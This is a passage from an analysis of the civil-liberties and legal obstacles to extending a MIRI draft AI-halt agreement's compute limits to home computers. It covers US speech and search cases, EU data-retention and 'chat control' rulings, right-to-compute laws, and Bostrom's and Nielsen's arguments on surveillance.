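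Any of the three differences could disappear if governments used similar technology to enforce a training limit on home computers, because they would have to see what each machine was computing and would probably need tamper-resistant hardware. The monitoring might still be more open than Clipper was if governments published the design and let independent experts test it.

### What the rulings mean for a ban on publishing

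The speech rulings hardly affect a limit on chips or training runs. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish programs, and neither court said that people have a right to run any program they like. The rulings are more relevant to the MIRI draft's research restrictions, which would forbid people to publish or teach banned methods.

A ban on describing a training method would go further than the encryption rules did. By the time of the 1999 appeal, the government let people publish cryptography papers and even print source code in books. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case relied on this when he argued that the rules targeted working software, not ideas. The government couldn't make that argument for a ban on descriptions. The Ninth Circuit majority wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

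The majority also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost couldn't go to court. Under an older Supreme Court ruling on film censorship, licensing officials must decide quickly, a judge must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case. An American law implementing the MIRI draft could include these safeguards. But the draft lets an international body decide which research to ban and revise the ban as the field develops, and a judge might find those decisions hard to review.

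The Sixth Circuit's approach gives the government a better chance. A restriction might survive if it served national security and the government could show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce it. Supporters of a halt would have to prove the danger of a superintelligence that nobody has built. They would also have trouble showing that the ban would help if researchers abroad were free to publish the same method. Evidence of a specific and imminent danger, such as a method that made catastrophic training runs possible on a PC, would greatly strengthen their case.

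Courts might be stricter still with a ban on papers. The Sixth Circuit applied its test to source code, which both expresses ideas and operates a machine. A paper that explains a training method in words and equations only expresses ideas, so the government would have less reason to treat it as a device. The 1979 dispute over the hydrogen-bomb article did not settle whether even nuclear secrecy can justify stopping a private citizen from publishing. These cases concern American law, and other countries in the coalition could ban such papers under their own rules.

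A publication ban could also suppress harmless work. One company told the National Research Council that it had removed all the cryptography from a product to avoid trouble with the export rules, even the identity-checking features that the rules exempted. AI researchers might similarly avoid permitted topics close to the banned ones. The boundary is hard to draw, too. Bernstein built Snuffle, a cipher covered by the export rules, using a tool that fell outside them. Someone might likewise turn a method from permitted research, such as climate modelling, into a better way to train general-purpose AI.

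## Civil-liberties objections to monitoring personal computers

The encryption cases were about what people may publish. Monitoring home computers raises objections based on other rights, which concern what a government may look at, whom it may suspect, and what it may do with the information. A design that addresses one of these objections may not address the others, though people tend to group them all as "surveillance".

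### What people would object to

A personal computer holds letters, photographs, medical records and unfinished writing, so anyone who can read it learns a lot about what its owner thinks. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that privacy lets people safely try out unpopular ideas, and that society later benefits from some of them. He points to accounts of Stalin's purges and the East German Stasi, in which people who feared betrayal by their own families stopped experimenting in thought and feeling. This objection is weaker against a detector that reads only a graphics card's temperature and power use, though even those readings show when someone is at home.

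Even if a monitoring system reads no files, it treats everyone as a suspect, because it checks millions of people without any evidence about them. Police normally need some evidence about a person before they investigate. The MIRI draft makes this worse for anyone who breaks its limits, because Scher and colleagues say that unauthorised AI development above them "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That is a sensible assumption about a hidden data centre, but if the limits fell to the level of a gaming PC, it would also cover a student who let a training run go on too long. A country could write a gentler rule into its own criminal law, and an American court would probably insist on one, since the Supreme Court held in Sandstrom v. Montana (1979) that a jury may not simply presume a defendant's intent.

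Some people would object to restrictions on their computers even if nobody monitored them. A graphics card that blocks every unapproved program reveals nothing about its owner, but it means people need permission to program. American courts have given source code some protection as speech, but they haven't recognised a general right to run it.

Governments also use surveillance powers for purposes nobody mentioned when the powers were introduced. In 2008, officials in Poole, England, used a law on investigatory powers to follow a family for about three weeks because they suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a school place. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. Software that recognises AI training would be easy to repurpose, because an update could make it detect banned books or a protest leaflet.

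The last objection is about who controls the system. The draft's possible verification methods for declared data centres include hardware that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. On home computers, the same hardware would give the American and Chinese governments a way to disable the machine of a journalist or an opposition party. Even if they never did, people who knew they could might be more careful about what they wrote.

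### What the rules would mean at three sizes

The draft's chip rules apply to any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Many of their requirements suit a data centre but would be strange in a home. Each government must give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The government must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip, and the body must approve the move. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, and nobody may resell their parts without permission.

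If the coalition lowered the limit to below one RTX 5090 and changed nothing else, anyone selling a used card to a friend would have to wait two weeks for international approval, and anyone whose card burned out would need a destruction certificate. If the register covered all 193 million graphics cards that Peddie's firm expects to be in use by 2030, governments would have to confirm nearly 800 million entries a year.

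Read literally, though, the draft would remove gaming cards from people's homes rather than monitor them there. Article V requires chips above the limit to be in declared facilities, and it forbids governments to spread them over more places than can feasibly be monitored. Keeping them in millions of homes would plainly break that rule. Owners could still use their chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider too onerous for small clusters because people already rent computing that way.

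| | 16 H100-equivalents | One top gaming card | An ordinary laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical owners | Companies, universities, a few rich individuals | Gamers, film editors, students, small firms | Most households that have a computer |
| What officials would have to inspect | Servers, mostly on business premises | A removable part of a home PC | The machine that holds the owner's private life |
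| What the owner loses if the chip moves to a declared facility | Physical possession, some speed and convenience | Good local graphics, and some control over their own work | Any private computer at all |
| What the owner loses if monitoring happens on the spot | Some commercial secrecy | Privacy about when and how they use the card | Privacy about nearly everything, if the monitoring reads files |

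The civil-liberties objection grows most when restrictions extend from gaming cards to laptops. An official can remove a graphics card from a PC without taking the owner's personal files. A laptop's processor does all of the machine's work, so nobody can remove it or monitor it closely without affecting everything the owner does on the laptop. This supports the view, weakly held by the contributor to MIRI's online material, that a ban on the best gaming cards would be bearable but a ban on laptops wouldn't.

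### American law on searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and their homes, papers and belongings against unreasonable searches. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, although they may search the person's pockets without one. The Court reasoned that a phone holds far more than a wallet, since even an ordinary phone of the time could store millions of pages of text. The same reasoning covers a home computer, so officials would normally need a warrant to search someone's files for AI training software, based on evidence about that person.

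The US government may still need a warrant if it collects data from a company instead of from the computer's owner. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the government obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search, even though the records belonged to the companies. A chip maker's record of months of a graphics card's activity would be similarly revealing. But the majority called its decision narrow and didn't consider collection methods involving national security.

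Watching a house from outside can also be a search. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents used a heat camera from the street to detect the lamps of an indoor marijuana farm, and the Court held that they had needed a warrant. A graphics card running day and night would give off heat too. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each household's consumption every 15 minutes. The judges ruled that collecting this data was a search but a reasonable one, because the city used it to run the power grid and not to prosecute people. They warned that their answer might change if the police could easily get the data. A programme to find illegal training runs would be closer to that situation.

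The best argument for a content-blind detector comes from Illinois v. Caballes (2005), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car isn't a search, because it reveals only whether the car contains something illegal. A detector that reported only illegal training might not count as a search for the same reason. However, the best published detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless work in its tests, so it would also reveal a lot about legal activity. The Court has also been stricter about homes, holding in Florida v. Jardines (2013) that bringing a drug dog to someone's front door was a search.

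### Inspections without suspicion

Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for constant inspection of private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't operate unless government meat inspectors are present. These are good precedents for monitoring a data centre, but they don't extend easily to homes.

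Government inspectors can sometimes get a warrant without evidence against a particular person. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), a tenant in San Francisco refused to let a housing inspector in. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that a judge could grant one based on reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the age of the buildings. A law might try to use such warrants to check graphics cards street by street. But someone checking a computer for an AI training program could see its owner's private files, whereas a housing inspector looks at wiring and plumbing. An official looking for illegal training would also be gathering evidence of a serious crime, while a housing inspector mainly wants to get the wiring fixed.

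Inspectors can enter some businesses without a warrant because their industries are closely regulated. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court listed only four such industries it had recognised: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels. Congress could try to add large AI data centres as a fifth, and the danger MIRI describes would be a strong argument for doing so. But the exception wouldn't cover someone who merely owns a gaming PC, because that isn't an industry.

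Courts may allow checks without suspicion in an emergency. In City of Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), the Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks that checked cars for drugs. It held that ordinary crime control couldn't justify stopping people without suspicion, but said the police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. If the government could show that someone in a particular city was about to finish training a superintelligence, a court might well let it check every computer there for a few days. The government would find it much harder to justify the same checks everywhere for thirty years.

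A treaty wouldn't remove these limits. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Court held that an international agreement can't free the government from the Bill of Rights. The statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the MIRI drafters use as a model, provides for inspectors to get a warrant when a site's owner refuses to let them in. Prosecutors later used the same statute against a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Court decided that Congress hadn't clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime. Judges might similarly refuse to apply an AI treaty to home computers unless Congress plainly said that it covered them.

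The US Constitution also lets the government take private property only if it pays for it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to centralise AI chips. At list prices, compensation would be about $2 billion for every million RTX 5090s, which is affordable. Payment would address the objection about property, but not the others.

### European law

European courts have dealt more directly with surveillance of whole populations. A 2006 European Union law required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. These covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The EU's Court of Justice struck the law down in 2014, in the Digital Rights Ireland case, partly because it applied to people with no connection to any crime. In 2016 the court ruled that member states also couldn't use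 their own laws to require such general retention to fight crime.

By this standard, a rule requiring every computer to keep a record of its heavy calculations for the authorities would probably be unlawful. But in 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the court allowed an exception. A government facing a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may order general retention for a limited period. It may also have software analyse everyone's traffic data while the threat lasts. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order. A government that believed MIRI could argue that superintelligence is such a threat. It could renew the order if the threat continued, but the court also said such retention must not become systematic, and retention throughout a halt lasting decades would probably violate that condition.

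In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, in a case about police software that secretly searched people's computers over the internet. The authorities may use such software only when there are concrete signs of danger to something of the highest importance, such as human life or the existence of the state, and normally only with a judge's approval. The danger of human extinction is serious enough to qualify, but a government wouldn't have concrete signs of danger from millions of people playing games.

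A European dispute over private messages shows how people might argue about monitoring personal computers. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. In practice, encrypted services would have to scan messages on the user's own device before encrypting them. Supporters pointed to the severe harm to children. Opponents, who called the plan "chat control", replied that services would search everybody's messages and that governments could later extend the search to other material.

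The European Parliament sided with the opponents on the main points in 2023, when it voted to protect end-to-end encryption and limit scanning orders to suspects. National governments argued for two more years before agreeing on a common position in November 2025, which dropped compulsory scanning too. Meanwhile, a temporary law, which the EU extended in 2024 until April 2026, let companies scan messages voluntarily.

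Compulsory scanning of private devices failed to win enough support even when its purpose was to stop child abuse. That crime undoubtedly exists, and stopping it is about as popular as any goal a government could have. A government that wanted to scan home computers for AI training would have to persuade people of a danger that many experts doubt. That danger would also threaten the people objecting, though, which might change some minds.

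### Right-to-compute laws

Some American politicians want to protect private computing by law. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It treats the ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes as part of the rights to property and free expression. The state may restrict that ability only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test American courts apply.

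The law's examples of compelling interests include requiring a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, dealing with fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and abating nuisances from data centres. Superintelligence isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive, and preventing everyone's death would surely count. The parties in court would argue over whether a particular limit was necessary and narrow enough. A limit of sixteen H100s might pass because it would affect almost no one, but it would be far harder to argue that a ban on ordinary laptops was narrow.

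The idea has spread, at least as a proposal. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed a similar amendment to the state's constitution, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state politicians, adopted a model version for other states.

These laws would do little to stop the MIRI agreement. Montana's statute binds Montana's state and local governments, and under the US Constitution a valid federal law or treaty overrides it. The laws matter more politically, since legislators passed Montana's when no government was close to restricting home computers, and a federal limit on those computers would face organised opponents from the start. Montana could also refuse to help enforce the limit, because the federal government can't order state police to carry out a federal programme.

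### Bostrom's case for much more surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for mass surveillance. He described a population wearing cameras to show what might be necessary to survive, while Barnett used the same picture to warn about an indefinite pause. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes and discusses the central passages of Bostrom's 2019 paper.

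Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the destruction of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He argues that states today can't reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose it, and that no mechanism reliably solves problems that require all countries to cooperate. He also argues that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

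Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The first ones took an enormous industrial project, but nobody knew they would until the physics was done. Nielsen adds that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the difficulty lies in materials and methods. If a simple method had existed, any angry person might have been able to destroy a city, and it is difficult to see how a free society could have lasted without some way of noticing such people in time.

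Bostrom concludes that a world where individuals could carry out acts of mass destruction would need preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. He thinks whether this is feasible depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether the police can tell it from behaviour nobody wants to ban. AI training on a home computer might take months, which would give the police time to intervene. But they would struggle to spot it, because it leaves few outward signs and looks much like gaming or film editing.

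A government would also have to stop different people than in the easy-nuclear case, where nearly all the danger comes from those who want to kill. Someone who trained a dangerous AI at home might be an ordinary programmer who hoped to cure a disease or get rich and believed the AI was safe. Watching known extremists would therefore miss most of these people. But they would be easier to deter than someone who wants to die, so the government could rely more on ordinary laws and penalties.

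Bostrom himself presents very intensive surveillance as an extreme measure, to consider if the hypothesis is probably true and a catastrophic technology is close. He also warns that building a ready-made system for totalitarian control is a risk, even if its builders never mean to use it that way. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and showing each official only the information they need.

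His argument shows that a right to privacy can't be absolute if one private act could kill everyone. People disagree about whether a home computer will ever make such an act possible. The answer depends on the minimum compute a dangerous AI needs, which nobody knows.

### Surveillance designed to protect liberty

Nielsen finds universal surveillance repugnant but thinks people dismiss the idea too quickly. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that detects catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some institutional. He is surprised that Apple, which knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, has done relatively little harm with the information, and he would like to understand why. He thinks there are probably many improvements nobody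 has tried, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight.

His most detailed example is the screening of synthetic DNA. Companies that make about 80% of it belong to a consortium whose members check each order against a database of dangerous germs. The members keep records of every order for at least eight years, and nothing obliges them ever to delete or encrypt the records. Nielsen describes three proposals for doing this with less intrusion, some of which a project called SecureDNA has built into a prototype:

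- The screening service compares encrypted sequences, so it never learns what the customer ordered.
- The company stores an encrypted record that it can't read. If a new disease appears, a third party can supply a key, much like a search warrant, to find out who ordered the matching DNA.
- The list of dangerous sequences stays encrypted too, so that it doesn't become a shopping list for terrorists.

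A graphics card could in principle keep an encrypted log of its work that nobody could read without a court's permission. This would meet much of the privacy objection and some of the objection that monitoring could be used for other purposes. Such logs wouldn't work as well for AI training as for DNA orders, which screeners can check against a list of known germs. There is no such list of dangerous training runs. DNA orders also go to a company, whereas a card's owner has the log at home and might tamper with it. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, nobody would be left to open the log afterward, so it would be useful mainly as a deterrent or for investigating a suspect before the run finishes.

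Nielsen also warns that defences create dangers. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American politicians and news organisations killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked on defences against biological weapons. A body that enforced an AI halt would create the same kind of danger. Its inspectors would read the code of approved training runs, and its research division would collect reports of banned discoveries. Over time, its files might become the world's best guide to building the AI it was supposed to prevent.

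He calls the idea a last resort. He thinks that under today's governing institutions, it could do as much harm as the problem it is meant to solve. He would judge any system by the principle that people need privacy most where they have the least power.

By that test, the MIRI draft protects the wrong people. Article VII allows lighter checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at national-security facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues allow this because governments wouldn't sign otherwise, and they still want to confirm that these facilities aren't training dangerous AI. But if the rules ever reached homes, private citizens couldn't negotiate the terms of their own inspection as a spy agency could.

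### MIRI's reply about authoritarian power

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their plan, including centralised AI hardware, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. Their main answer is that the world is already heading for something worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from keeping that control permanently. A halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first.

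They also argue that the powers they want aren't new. The United States already carries out extensive surveillance, including of its own people, controls exports, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where the agreement would expand a government's powers, they suggest narrow legal authority, control shared between countries, and transparency.

The comparison with a race is a serious argument, but it fits poorly with MIRI's other beliefs. MIRI doesn't expect companies to be able to make a superintelligence obey anyone, so in its view a race would usually end in extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument should appeal more to people who are optimistic about controlling AI but worried about who would control it.

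The reply also covers only the agreement as it stands, which monitors data centres and researchers, and compares it with an unrestrained race. Once the limit reached consumers, governments would have to choose between a halt that monitors homes and one that doesn't. The comparison with a race doesn't settle that choice, because the agreement as a whole could be better than a race even if monitoring homes weren't worthwhile.

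The earlier rule of thumb, which weighs the extinction risk that enforcement removes against the tyranny it might cause, can give different answers for data centres and home computers. Tyranny is again counted as half as bad as extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring data centres would prevent 90% of the risk of extinction and create a 2% chance of tyranny. Monitoring them would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above about 1%. If adding home computers would raise the protection to 95% and the chance of tyranny to 20%, the extra monitoring would do more harm than good even if extinction were otherwise certain.

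The result changes if home computers become a main route to dangerous AI. Suppose that by then monitoring data centres alone would prevent only 30% of the risk, and that monitoring homes too would raise this to 70%, with the same added harm from tyranny as before. Monitoring homes would then be worthwhile if the risk were above about 23%. Many people at MIRI put the risk far higher. Someone who shares their estimates could therefore be driven to accept home monitoring, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

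The proposed safeguards would protect a company much better than a household. Inspectors of a large training run would get supervised access to the data, the system would log what they look at, and they could not take storage devices away. A company running a data centre has lawyers who can hold inspectors to these rules. Disputes under Article XI are between governments, so a person whose computer officials had wrongly seized would have to rely on domestic courts, which may be absent or ineffective where that person lives.

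Sharing control between countries stops the United States or China from quietly bending the rules, which is valuable for monitoring data centres. But Article X requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments so that each can check the other. If that included readings from home computers, each government would receive information about people in the other country. A Chinese dissident living in America might reasonably fear that more than surveillance by either government alone.

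A coalition could keep household data from foreign governments by storing it inside each country and sharing only totals. Each government would then have to trust the other's account of what people were doing at home, and the draft agreement exists largely because the two sides don't trust each other that much.
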